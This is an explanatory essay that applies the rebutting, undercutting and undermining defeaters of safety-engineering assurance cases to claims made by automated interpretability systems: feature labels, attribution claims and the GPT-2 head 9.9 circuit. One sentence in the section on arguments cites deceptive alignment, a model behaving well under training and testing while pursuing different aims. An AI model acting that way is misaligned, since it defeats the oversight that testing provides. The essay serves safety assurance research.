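# Rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters for claims produced by automated interpretability

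## What an AI interpreter reports and how its findings are supported

Automated interpretability is the use of AI models to explain the internal workings of a neural network. The wider field of interpretability studies what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. For years researchers inspected networks by hand, one unit at a time, but large networks have too many units for that. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. Later systems have labelled millions of units, reported what caused a particular answer and planned their own experiments. An AI interpreter is the system that produces the explanation, and the target model is the network it explains.

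An interpreter's output is a claim about the target model. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim, or the argument for it, a defeater. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim, and an undermining defeater challenges the evidence itself. Interpretability researchers have documented many failures of these kinds but rarely use these terms, so classifying their results this way is a judgement from outside their field.

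### Features, sparse autoencoders and attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. Researchers have often found that a single neuron, which is one unit within a layer, is active in several unrelated contexts, which makes it hard to describe briefly. A direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of many activations, can have a clearer meaning. A feature is a neuron or direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning.

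A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for finding such directions. Researchers train it to rewrite the target model's activations as a few active features out of a great many, with as little loss as possible. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used several SAEs, including one with about 131,000 features, a few dozen of which are active on an average token.

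An attention head moves information between tokens. When the model processes a token, the head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. This spread is called its attention pattern. The head then mixes information from these tokens in proportion to their weights, transforms it, and adds the result to the current position. GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers number both from zero, so "head 9.9" is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

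### Three forms of finding

A feature label is a short text that describes what a feature responds to or does. For one feature, the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues produced a label that begins "Words or phrases associated with concepts of spatial or temporal separation". It lists buffers, zones and cushions as examples, then adds "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, from the television show, which look similar but mean something else. The label is odd, but it yields a definite prediction about which texts will activate the feature.

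An attribution claim says that a certain input or feature was responsible for a certain output. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, gives the hypothetical example of a doctor using a diagnostic model. The patient has a cough and shortness of breath and has just taken a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection and antibiotics. When the doctor asks why, an interpreter reports that the model put too much weight on the link between coughing and lung infection and discounted the flight, which might have pointed to jet lag. The interpreter cites as evidence that SAE features related to lung infection are strongly active and those for air travel and jet lag are inactive.

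The case is invented and the system is a proposal, but working systems already answer questions of this type. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues built a group of AI agents that answers plain-language questions, such as whether irrelevant features drove a prediction. The agents follow an attribution graph, which maps features and their causal effects on one another. On three test tasks, the system did as well as or better than methods that didn't use the graph.

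A circuit claim is a claim that certain components carry out a task, each with a stated role. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that first mentions Mary and John going to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Across 100,000 sentences of this pattern, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 belong to the last step. They are "name movers", which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the sentence,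 where the model predicts the next word.

Wang and colleagues reached this conclusion by hand, from several kinds of evidence. They ran the model on a task sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names, and let the change affect the final prediction only directly, not through other heads. For a few heads, including 9.9, this sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. They then found that the heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. Finally, they calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

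### The label pipeline

Most feature labels come from a procedure whose steps people choose in advance, with language models doing the reading and writing. In Paulo and colleagues' version, the target model first runs over 10 million tokens of ordinary text while a program records where each feature is active. For each feature, the program then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the active words and lists how strongly the feature responded to each. A second language model, the explainer, receives these passages with instructions to describe their common pattern concisely. Paulo and colleagues estimate that the procedure costs about $200 for a million features.

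The choice of passages shown to the explainer affects the label. The simplest method is to show only the texts on which the feature is most active. For the "buffer" feature, this produced a narrower label about things that separate or protect one thing from another, with no mention of buffs or Buffy. Passages drawn from the whole range of activity produced the broader label.

The third step is to grade the label. A scorer, usually another language model, receives the label and new texts without their activations, and predicts where the feature is active. If the label is good, these predictions should be accurate. Researchers set this task in three main ways.

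In simulation, which OpenAI introduced with the GPT-2 neurons, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on every single token. The grade is the correlation between the predicted and the true values. With $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, and a bar for the average over all tokens in the test texts, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

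A grade of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, while guessing would give 0. The measure ignores scale, so a scorer that predicts double the true value everywhere still gets 1. By this standard, most of the GPT-2 explanations were poor. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, whose explanations had a grade of at least 0.8.

Detection is coarser and takes less compute. The scorer reads a whole passage and predicts, yes or no, whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Paulo and colleagues demonstrate the task to their scorer with an invented label, words for the "tight end" position in American football. The correct answer is yes for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

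In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the label. For the football label, a passage with "tight end" marked is correct. A passage about football coaches with "about" and "men" marked is incorrect, even though the passage is on a related subject.

Researchers summarise the yes-or-no answers from detection and fuzzing in different ways. Paulo and colleagues report accuracy. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use the area under the curve, which is the chance that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen active example above a randomly chosen inactive one. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, uses balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on active and inactive examples. Balancing matters because test sets can be uneven. Chen examined test sets on Neuronpedia,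 a public website that stores feature labels and their grades, and a typical set for a GPT-2 small feature has twenty active passages and five inactive ones. A scorer that always answered yes would be right 80% of the time on such a set, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The three tests measure different things, so a label can do well on one and badly on another. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 in fuzzing, where the scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked words. It scored 0.19 in simulation, where the scorer had to identify which part of the address the feature responds to. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection. It described the right kind of word but gave the scorer little indication of which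 passages the feature responds to.

All three tests concern where a feature is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call this approach entirely correlational, since it may miss how the feature affects the model's output. The other type of label, which describes what a feature does, requires an intervention. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation when they activate it, although no simple description of the input predicts when it will be active. For such features, they have an explainer describe the effect, then test whether a scorer assigns that description a higher probability after seeing text the model wrote under the intervention.

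### The agent loop

In the other approach, the AI interpreter chooses the experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent to study circuits. A researcher gives it a task, 20 example sentences, and one component that earlier work has placed in the circuit, and the agent has to say what that component does. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1, which the researchers found had memorised the published account of the indirect-object circuit.

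The agent has three main tools. The logit lens puts an intermediate result, such as the output of one head, through the model's last step, which turns activations into a probability for each possible next token. This shows which words that result would make most likely on its own. Activation patching replaces a component's output on one sentence with its output on another and measures how the final prediction changes. The component was helping if the right word becomes less likely, and hindering if it becomes more likely. The attention tool returns a head's attention pattern from a chosen position. It leaves out the special token at the start of the text, which tends to receive a lot of attention, and rescales the rest, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 0.59 that Wang and colleagues reported. A small helper function numbers the tokens in a sentence so that the agent can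 give the other tools the right position.

The agent works in rounds. Before the first round, a program runs the logit lens and the attention tool on ten of the sentences and gives the agent the results. In each round the agent reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses to explain them (the printed instructions specify two to five), and requests experiments to tell the hypotheses apart, giving a purpose for each. An outside program runs the experiments and returns the numbers. The instructions state that observation alone cannot establish a causal role, so they require at least some patching. The run ends when the agent writes a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments, so the agent decides when the evidence is enough. Haklay and colleagues counted an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls for each component. After every component has a description, Claude sorts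 the components into groups with a shared function, without further experiments.

Haklay and colleagues print parts of one run, on head 9.9. In the opening results, the head's attention from the final "to" was 0.81 on Joseph in a sentence where Gregory was the giver, and 0.87 on Ryan in one where Kenneth was. The logit lens often showed a probability above 0.9 for the attended name. From this the agent formed five hypotheses. The head might pick out the recipient of a gift, the person who is not acting, whatever the verb, or the first name in a phrase like "X and Y". It might also attend to an early position in the sentence, or combine grammar with the meaning of giving. To distinguish between these hypotheses, the agent wrote new sentences that replaced giving with talking or listening, swapped the order of the names, or added a third person, and it also requested a patching experiment.

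The final hypothesis was that head 9.9 finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name as the recipient. The agent reported attention weights typically between 0.7 and 0.95 on that name, a logit-lens probability near 1, and a fall of 0.08 to 0.16 in the probability of the right answer after what it called ablation. Ablation means removing the head's contribution, but the agent could intervene only by patching, so it must have replaced the head's output with its output from another sentence. The agent also claimed that the head works for people but not for companies, and that it carries information about position rather than the identity of the name. Neither detail is in the account of Wang and colleagues. The second is hard to reconcile with copying, because if the head copies names, its output from a sentence about other people should carry their names, and the agent reported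 that it did not.

### From finding to argument

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has some property such as safety. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares it to a court case, where a lawyer has to explain why the fingerprints and witness testimony support the verdict. A large assurance case is a hierarchy in which lower claims are reasons for higher ones.

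Findings about a model's internals could serve as low-level evidence in an assurance case. Developers now rely mainly on training a model to respond well and testing whether it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that these behavioural measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training and testing while its real aims differ. Evidence about how a model arrives at its answers might reveal problems that the answers conceal. Barez and colleagues also say it is unclear whether present methods are good enough for this. Building an assurance case is one way to find out, because it requires each step of the argument to be stated explicitly.

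Goodenough and colleagues write the basic step as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S, T, … are defeaters, which nobody can list completely. Three parts of the argument need exact wording: the claim, which is what the interpreter asserts; the evidence statement, which describes what somebody observed; and the inference rule, which is the general statement that licenses the step from the evidence to the claim. Reports of interpretability results usually include the claim and the evidence but leave the rule implicit, so the rules below are reconstructions.

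| Finding | Claim | Inference rule | Evidence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature label | The feature responds to words for separation in space or time, and to "buff" and similar words. | If a scorer that has only the label can tell where a feature is active in new texts, the label usually describes what the feature responds to. | With this label, the scorer's accuracy was 0.93 in detection and 0.95 in fuzzing. |
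| Attribution claim | The model suggested a lung infection because it stressed the cough and discounted the long flight. | If features related to one factor are strongly active and features related to another are inactive, the output usually rests on the first factor and neglects the other. | On this patient's details, lung-infection features were strongly active, and air-travel and jet-lag features were inactive. |
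| Circuit claim | Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies the indirect object's name to the end of the sentence. | If a head attends mostly to one name, its output alone favours that name, and replacing its output makes the name less likely, the head usually copies that name. | At the final "to", head 9.9 typically gave 0.7 to 0.95 of its attention to the recipient's name, the logit lens gave that name a probability near 1, and replacing the head's output lowered the name's probability by 0.08 to 0.16. |

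The argument about head 9.9 is the fullest of the three because its evidence covers each part of what "copies" means. The attention pattern shows where the head reads, the logit lens shows what it writes, and patching shows that what it writes has a modest effect on the prediction. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so a fall of 0.08 to 0.16 would leave most of that probability in place. This is roughly what one would expect if heads 9.6 and 10.0 do the same job. The claim, as worded, therefore gives head 9.9 a role in the task without making it indispensable.

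## Rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters defined

The argument about head 9.9 is defeasible, meaning that its evidence makes the claim reasonable to accept but doesn't guarantee it, so new information could overturn it. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, trace the term to the philosophy of law, where H. L. A. Hart pointed out in the late 1940s that an otherwise binding contract can fail if certain defeating conditions are present. Other philosophers found the same pattern in ethics and in everyday beliefs about the world, and tried to work out how a reasonable argument can go wrong. Safety engineers later took their three kinds of defeater from this work.

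### Toulmin's rebuttals

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin illustrated the parts of an ordinary argument with the claim that a man called Harry is a British subject. The evidence is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the rule connecting it to the claim is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The rule has exceptions, which Toulmin called rebuttals, so the claim needs a qualifier such as "presumably". Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, lists the two rebuttals that Toulmin gave for Harry: both his parents might have been aliens, or he might have become a naturalised American.

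These exceptions affect the claim differently. If Harry gave up his British status to become an American, the claim is false. If his parents were aliens, his birthplace no longer shows that he is British, but he could still be British for another reason. Toulmin called both exceptions rebuttals. Bex and Prakken, in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic*, find him unclear on whether a rebuttal supports the opposite conclusion or only stops the rule from applying, although a later book he wrote with colleagues favours the weaker reading. They also observe that Toulmin did not consider attacks on the evidence, such as the discovery that Harry was born elsewhere.

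Verheij rebuilt Toulmin's scheme in formal logic and found five statements that an opponent could dispute. Two are the evidence and the claim. The other three concern the step between them: the general rule, the application of that rule to Harry, and the resulting statement that if Harry was born in Bermuda, he is British. The rule is worth distinguishing from its application because a rule can be bad in general, or good in general but fail in a particular case. The classification that safety engineers use puts both failures under undercutting.

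### Pollock's two kinds of defeater

The American philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters in 1970, apparently without direct influence from Toulmin. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) illustrates undercutting with an object that looks red, which gives an observer reason to believe that it is red. The observer then learns that a red light is shining on it, and that red light can make things look red when they are not. This information is an undercutting defeater because it removes the observer's reason to believe that the object is red. It gives no reason to think that the object is some other colour, since red objects also look red in red light. A rebutting defeater would be a reason to deny that the object is red, such as the word of someone who saw it in daylight and says that it is white.

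Pollock uses a conditional to distinguish undercutting from rebutting defeaters. The object's red appearance supports the conclusion that it is red because, in normal conditions, it would not look red unless it were red. An undercutting defeater is any reason to deny this conditional. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion without disputing the conditional.

A second example, from Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, shows how the two kinds interact. Someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. A black swan would rebut this conclusion with certainty. The testimony of Herbert, an ornithologist who says that not all swans are white, also rebuts it, even though experts are sometimes wrong. Then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts the inference from Herbert's testimony. It does not show that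 Herbert said something else, or that what he said is false, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. Because Herbert's testimony no longer counts against the conclusion, the white swans are once again a good reason to think that all swans are white.

Rebutting defeat works in both directions. If Herbert's statement is evidence against the general conclusion about swans, the evidence for that conclusion is also evidence against his statement. Pollock holds that when two such arguments are equally strong, one should accept neither conclusion. In his example, people in a windowless room hear from one reliable person that it is raining and from another that it is not, so they should form no belief about the weather. Undercutting has no such symmetry, because Herbert's opinion about swans is not evidence about Simon's reliability.

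One type of undercutting defeater applies to rules that contain the word "usually". Suppose that most things of type F have property G, and that some particular thing is an F. It is then reasonable to conclude that it has G. Pollock holds that this inference fails if the thing also belongs to a narrower type H for which the probability is different:

$$P(G \mid F \text{ and } H) \neq P(G \mid F)$$

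Prakken and Horty give the standard example. Nine out of ten observed birds fly, so Tweety, a bird, can presumably fly. But Tweety is a penguin, so the figure for birds in general is no longer the right one to use. The inference rules behind feature labels, attribution claims and circuit claims are generalisations of this kind. For example, a label that predicts a feature's activity well might usually describe the feature correctly, but much less often when the feature is rarely active. Anyone who learned that a feature was in such a group would have to stop relying on the general rule for it.

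### Prakken's attacks on premises

Pollock took rebutting and undercutting defeaters to be the only kinds. One of his definitions, which Verheij quotes, requires a defeater to be logically consistent with the stated reason, which rules out undermining defeaters. If the reason is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the discovery that he was born in London contradicts it and so is not a defeater under this definition.

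In *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*, Prakken (2009) added attacks on premises, which he called undermining. He drew on Gerard Vreeswijk, who had noticed in 1993 that some logicians located an argument's weakness only in its premises and others only in its reasoning. Prakken's framework allows an argument to have both weaknesses. This matters for interpretability, where a measurement can be wrong and the rule for interpreting it can also fail.

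Prakken also distinguishes between attacking a premise and defeating it. Some premises are axioms, which nobody can attack. An attack on an ordinary premise succeeds or fails depending on how the attacking argument compares with the premise. A vague suspicion about a careful measurement would therefore attack it but probably not defeat it.

### What each kind implies

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein brought the three kinds into safety engineering at the Software Engineering Institute, part of Carnegie Mellon University. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues fill in the basic step of an argument with one defeater of each kind:

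$$\text{if } E \text{ then (usually) } C, \text{ unless } R,\ U \text{ or } M$$

Here R is the rebutting defeater, U the undercutting one and M the undermining one. With I for the statement that the inference rule is valid and ¬ for "not", the defeaters have these consequences:

$$R \rightarrow \neg C \qquad\quad U \rightarrow \neg I \qquad\quad M \rightarrow \neg E$$

If R is true, the claim is false. If U is true, the rule does not license the conclusion. If M is true, the evidence statement is false. The claim can be true or false if U or M is true.

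Goodenough and colleagues rework Toulmin's example to show this. The evidence is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that he is a British citizen, and the rule is that all persons born in Bermuda are British citizens. A rebutting defeater is that Harry renounced his citizenship, in which case he is not a British citizen, wherever he was born.

Harry's birth in Bermuda is evidence for the claim that he is a British citizen. An undercutting defeater is the fact that his parents were both US citizens who had not legally settled in Bermuda when he was born, because birth there does not by itself make the child of such parents British. Harry may still be a British citizen, since he could have lived in the United Kingdom long enough to apply for citizenship and obtain it. The evidence is still true, but it is no longer a good reason to believe the claim.

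An undermining defeater is that Harry was born in London. This makes the statement that he was born in Bermuda false, so the argument no longer supports the claim that he is British. It does not make the claim false, and most readers would probably think the claim more likely after hearing it. A fault in an argument is therefore not always a reason to reject its conclusion.

Pollock defines a rebutting defeater more broadly than Goodenough and colleagues do. They require a condition that makes the claim false without exception, such as Harry's renunciation of his citizenship. Pollock counts any reason to deny the claim, so a neighbour's remark that Harry had renounced his citizenship would be enough. Pollock's definition suits experiments on neural networks better, because they rarely contradict a claim with certainty. On this definition, a rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the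 claim is false. Similarly, an undermining defeater is a reason to think that the evidence statement is false.

If any of the three defeaters is true, the birthplace argument cannot justify confidence that Harry is British. Some defeaters also make the claim false, but Goodenough and colleagues say this makes no difference for their purposes, because they aim to remove every reason for doubt. Distinguishing the three kinds is useful mainly for deciding where to look for defeaters. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein tell reviewers to look for counterexamples to each claim, conditions in which each rule would fail, and reasons why each piece of evidence might not be valid.

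Their example also uses Tweety. Learning that Tweety is a penguin rebuts the claim that Tweety can fly. Learning that Tweety is a young bird of a species that flies undercuts the inference from being a bird to being able to fly. If Tweety is a bat, the premise that Tweety is a bird is false. Pollock's rule about narrower types would make the penguin an undercutting defeater too, and some interpretability results are just as hard to classify.

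### Static analysis as an older case

Engineers relied on machine-made findings about complex systems long before language models could produce them. In static analysis, for example, a program searches another program's code for errors without running it. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, uses static analysis results to argue that a system is acceptably reliable. He defines acceptable reliability as a probability of less than 0.001 that the system fails when needed, with 99% statistical certainty. His argument has one main defeater of each kind.

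| Part of the argument | What it states | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system is acceptably reliable. | Rebutting: unless the code contains errors of a type that static analysis can detect. |
| Inference rule | If the code contains no errors of that type, the system is acceptably reliable. | Undercutting: unless the system has errors of other types that users encounter too often. |
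| Evidence statement | The analysis results show no errors of that type. | Undermining: but the analysis overlooked some of them. |

An error in the code would be a reason to think the system unreliable. The analysis results support the claim indirectly, because they are a reason to think there is no such error. An error may not count as a rebutting defeater under Goodenough and colleagues' strict definition from 2012, because an error in code that almost never runs could leave the probability of failure below 0.001. It does count in Pollock's sense, because it is a reason to deny the claim.

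The undercutting defeater is more serious. Goodenough lists several types of error that static analysis cannot detect, including timing errors, interfaces that lead users into mistakes, and faults in the specification. Code can be free of every detectable error and still do the wrong thing, perhaps because its requirements are wrong. The undermining defeater concerns errors that the analysis should have found but missed, for instance because nobody ran it on all the code.

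A better analyser would reduce the undermining doubt but not the undercutting doubt. Goodenough points out that people call evidence "weak" in both situations. Eyewitness testimony is weaker than video because we have more reasons to doubt its accuracy. A report of no statically detectable errors is weak evidence of reliability even when the report is accurate, because little follows from it. The same ambiguity can confuse a discussion of interpretability. A critic who calls a feature label's score weak evidence might mean that the scorer made mistakes, which more careful scoring could correct, or that even an accurate score is little evidence of what the feature does.

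An inference can be defeated even when its evidence is a mathematical proof, one of the most reliable kinds of evidence. In *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, Goodenough and Weinstock (2015) consider a physical triangle with sides of about 3 and 4 and roughly a right angle between them. Pythagoras' theorem proves that the third side of the ideal triangle is exactly 5, and the claim is that the physical triangle's third side is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. Suppose there is 99% confidence that each measured side is within 0.02 of its stated length and that the angle is within one degree of 90. Goodenough and Weinstock calculate that the third side is then within 0.02 of 5 with only 66% confidence, and that 99% confidence requires a margin of 0.05. The theorem is certain, but it describes the ideal triangle, and the physical one may differ by enough to defeat the inference.

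Their more realistic example is a proof that an unauthorised user cannot start an engine. The proof uses a simplified model of the authentication protocol, which checks who the user is. A mistake in the proof would undermine the evidence. Even a flawless proof would leave two undercutting defeaters. The simplified model might not match the real protocol, and the theorem might not correctly express what the engineers meant by "cannot start the engine". SAE features raise a similar problem, because an SAE reproduces the target model's activations with some loss, so a finding about the features might not hold for the target model.

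The comparison with static analysis is limited because an AI interpreter makes decisions that engineers using static analysis mostly make themselves. A static analyser searches for types of error that its designers chose and reports any it finds. An AI interpreter also writes the claim, and an agent decides which evidence to collect and when to stop. One mistaken idea, such as that a head must be tracking grammar, could therefore influence the choice of test sentences, the reading of the results and the wording of the conclusion.

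### Eliminative argumentation

Eliminative argumentation starts from the reasons for doubting a claim, whereas people usually support a claim by collecting evidence in its favour. Goodenough defines confidence as "absence of doubt". The principle is that confidence in a claim grows as people identify reasons for doubt and eliminate them, which means showing by evidence or argument that they are false. Goodenough and colleagues take this principle from Francis Bacon and the twentieth-century philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen.

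The 2013 paper applies the method to the claim that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous. A rebutting defeater is that users made errors because they misread the markings. The engineers have logs that show no user errors, which seem to eliminate this defeater. An undermining defeater is that the logs are inaccurate. The inference from the logs to the claim also relies on the rule that if nobody observed any errors, the markings are unambiguous. This rule fails if there were too few trials to expose an ambiguity, if the users were not typical, or if they used the device in unusual conditions. The engineers have eliminated the doubt about the number of trials but have not yet addressed the doubts about the users or the conditions.

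In this method, favourable evidence has no value until someone can name the doubt it removes. Goodenough and colleagues even call a successful test result meaningless by itself. The same would apply to a high score for a feature label. The score might eliminate the doubt that the label is too vague to predict anything, without bearing on the doubt that the feature has some further effect on the output that the label omits. Goodenough and colleagues record progress as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, and they do not treat this count as a probability.

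The search for defeaters can go on indefinitely, because evidence that eliminates one defeater can have defeaters itself, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all. Goodenough and colleagues accept this. In practice, they stop when a statement is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible. They argue that every safety case is open to revision anyway, and that their method only makes this visible. That is reasonable, but it depends on reviewers knowing which doubts are credible. Engineers have decades of experience with keypads and static analysis but much less with how AI interpreters fail, so a short list of doubts about an interpreter's finding may only mean that people haven't looked very hard.

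The method is not standard practice throughout safety engineering. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes it as a contrary approach that some people favour, in which a negative argument refutes every reason why the main claim could be false. The report's own approach also uses defeaters, and its software supports eliminative arguments. One commercial example is BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. It used eliminative induction for a safety certification in 2018, after using other methods for earlier ones. The company says the technique lets reviewers doubt the structure of an argument as well as its evidence, and appears to make the assurance case more honest.

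### The three kinds applied to head 9.9

Interpretability studies mostly do not use these terms. To place one of their results, a reader has to work out which claim it bears on, what evidence supports that claim and which rule connects them. The claim that head 9.9 copies the recipient's name could face one defeater of each kind:

- **Rebutting:** The head passes on the name's position and a later component looks up the name, which is close to what the agent itself reported.
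- **Undercutting:** In every sentence tested, the recipient's name was also the only name that appeared just once, so a head that copies any unrepeated name would have produced the same results.
- **Undermining:** Because the attention tool rescales its figures, the head probably gave the recipient's name less attention than the evidence statement reports.

The rebutting defeater is hard to reconcile with the logit lens result, which showed the name in the head's output. The undercutting defeater is a conjecture that could be tested with new sentences that repeat the recipient's name and use another name only once. The flaw in the attention figures is minor. Even the lower average that Wang and colleagues measured is more than half, and a head that gives that much attention to one name could well be copying it.

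## Rebutting defeaters: evidence that the finding is false

A rebutting defeater has to conflict with what the interpreter claimed, so the wording of the claim determines which observations count against it. Feature labels are hard to pin down in this respect because they are usually short phrases, such as "third-person singular verbs". A label could mean that the feature is active on every text that fits the description, that it is active on no other text, or both. Let $L(x)$ stand for "text $x$ fits the label", $a(x)$ for the feature's highest activation on any token of $x$, and $\tau$ for the level above which the feature counts as active. The possible claims are then:

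$$\text{Coverage: } L(x) \rightarrow a(x) > \tau \qquad\quad \text{Exclusivity: } a(x) > \tau \rightarrow L(x)$$

A text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature contradicts coverage, and a text outside the description that does activate it contradicts exclusivity. Hardly any label would pass either test on every possible text, so researchers measure how often a label fails, and readers have to judge how many exceptions to allow before calling it false.

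### Text written to fit the label

Generative accuracy is a direct test of coverage. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give a language model nothing but the label and ask it to write sentences that should activate the feature. They then run the target model on each sentence and record the feature's highest activation. A sentence succeeds if this value is more than half of the highest activation in the ten example texts that the explainer saw. For $N$ sentences $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the grade is the fraction that succeed:

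$$\text{generative accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[a(x_k) > \tau\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Han and colleagues applied the test to labels from Neuronpedia's standard method, using ten features from each of twelve layers across three models. The average generative accuracy per layer ranged from 0.09 to 0.75 and was below 0.6 in eleven of the twelve layers. The same labels looked much better when a scorer used them to predict activity on existing texts, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.70. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.65 but the generative accuracy was only 0.09. The results probably differ because Han and colleagues chose the existing texts by how strongly they activate the feature, so few of them would have fitted the label without activating the feature.

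One feature in that layer had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It activated on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't", which are just as common, so the label is false for those two.

SAGE is a set of GPT-5 agents that propose several labels for a feature, write sentences to test them, and revise the labels based on the resulting activations. Its labels scored between 0.23 and 0.97, higher than the standard labels in every layer. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since SAGE improves its labels using much the same test that is later used to score them.

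Ten features per layer is a small sample. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 300 features in each of six layers, with ten sentences per label. Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, succeeded on 16% to 38% of sentences, depending on the layer. Labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 19% to 56%. The researchers also trained their own explainer to prefer labels whose sentences strongly activate the feature, and its labels succeeded on 27% to 58%. Every set of labels failed on more than 40% of sentences in every layer.

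These failures don't all contradict the label. A sentence that brings a feature to 40% of its known maximum counts as a failure, although the feature has clearly responded. A more lenient test from the same study avoids this problem. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five have a higher average activation. The default labels passed for only 38% to 70% of features. For the rest, text that fitted the label activated the feature no more than text that didn't, so it is hard to see how the label could be a good description of the feature.

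In some cases the feature did not activate at all on text that fit its label. GPT-5 had labelled a feature in Llama-3.1-8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends" gave an activation of zero. SAEExplainer labelled the same feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing invented titles of this kind gave an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so GPT-5's category included the trigger, but it also included thousands of verbs that don't affect the feature.

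Exclusivity is harder to test by writing sentences, because an SAE feature is inactive on most text and a few neutral sentences are unlikely to reveal a second trigger. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, with the default labels, average activation was 19.0 on sentences meant to activate the feature and 0.6 on sentences meant not to. The low second figure is therefore weak evidence of exclusivity. It is better to start from texts that activate the feature and check whether the label describes them.

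### A manual check of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels by hand for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The labels came from Delphi, an open-source library that runs the standard label pipeline. They compared each label with a human explanation of the same feature and judged the label against five criteria, including that it should account for most of the feature's activity, be brief, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one criterion. Some of these failures show that a label is false, while others concern its usefulness.

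| Type of failure | Labels | Does it contradict the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Factually wrong | 2 | Yes. |
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Excess breadth contradicts coverage, and excess narrowness contradicts exclusivity. |
| Describes inputs when the feature is really about the output | 7 | Only if the label is supposed to state what the feature does. |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | No. |

One of the factually wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". An 89-word label listed days of the week and markers of time ranges, where "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. Thousands of labels that long would be tedious to read, but a label's length isn't evidence that it is false.

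The output features are less clear cases. Parkhamchuk and Payne found one that predicts a next word related to applications, but Delphi's label described the preceding text. They call such labels wrong, and this one does misdescribe the feature's function. But it is probably a fair description of when the feature is active, since it let a scorer detect the feature's activity with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 55% for the human explanation.

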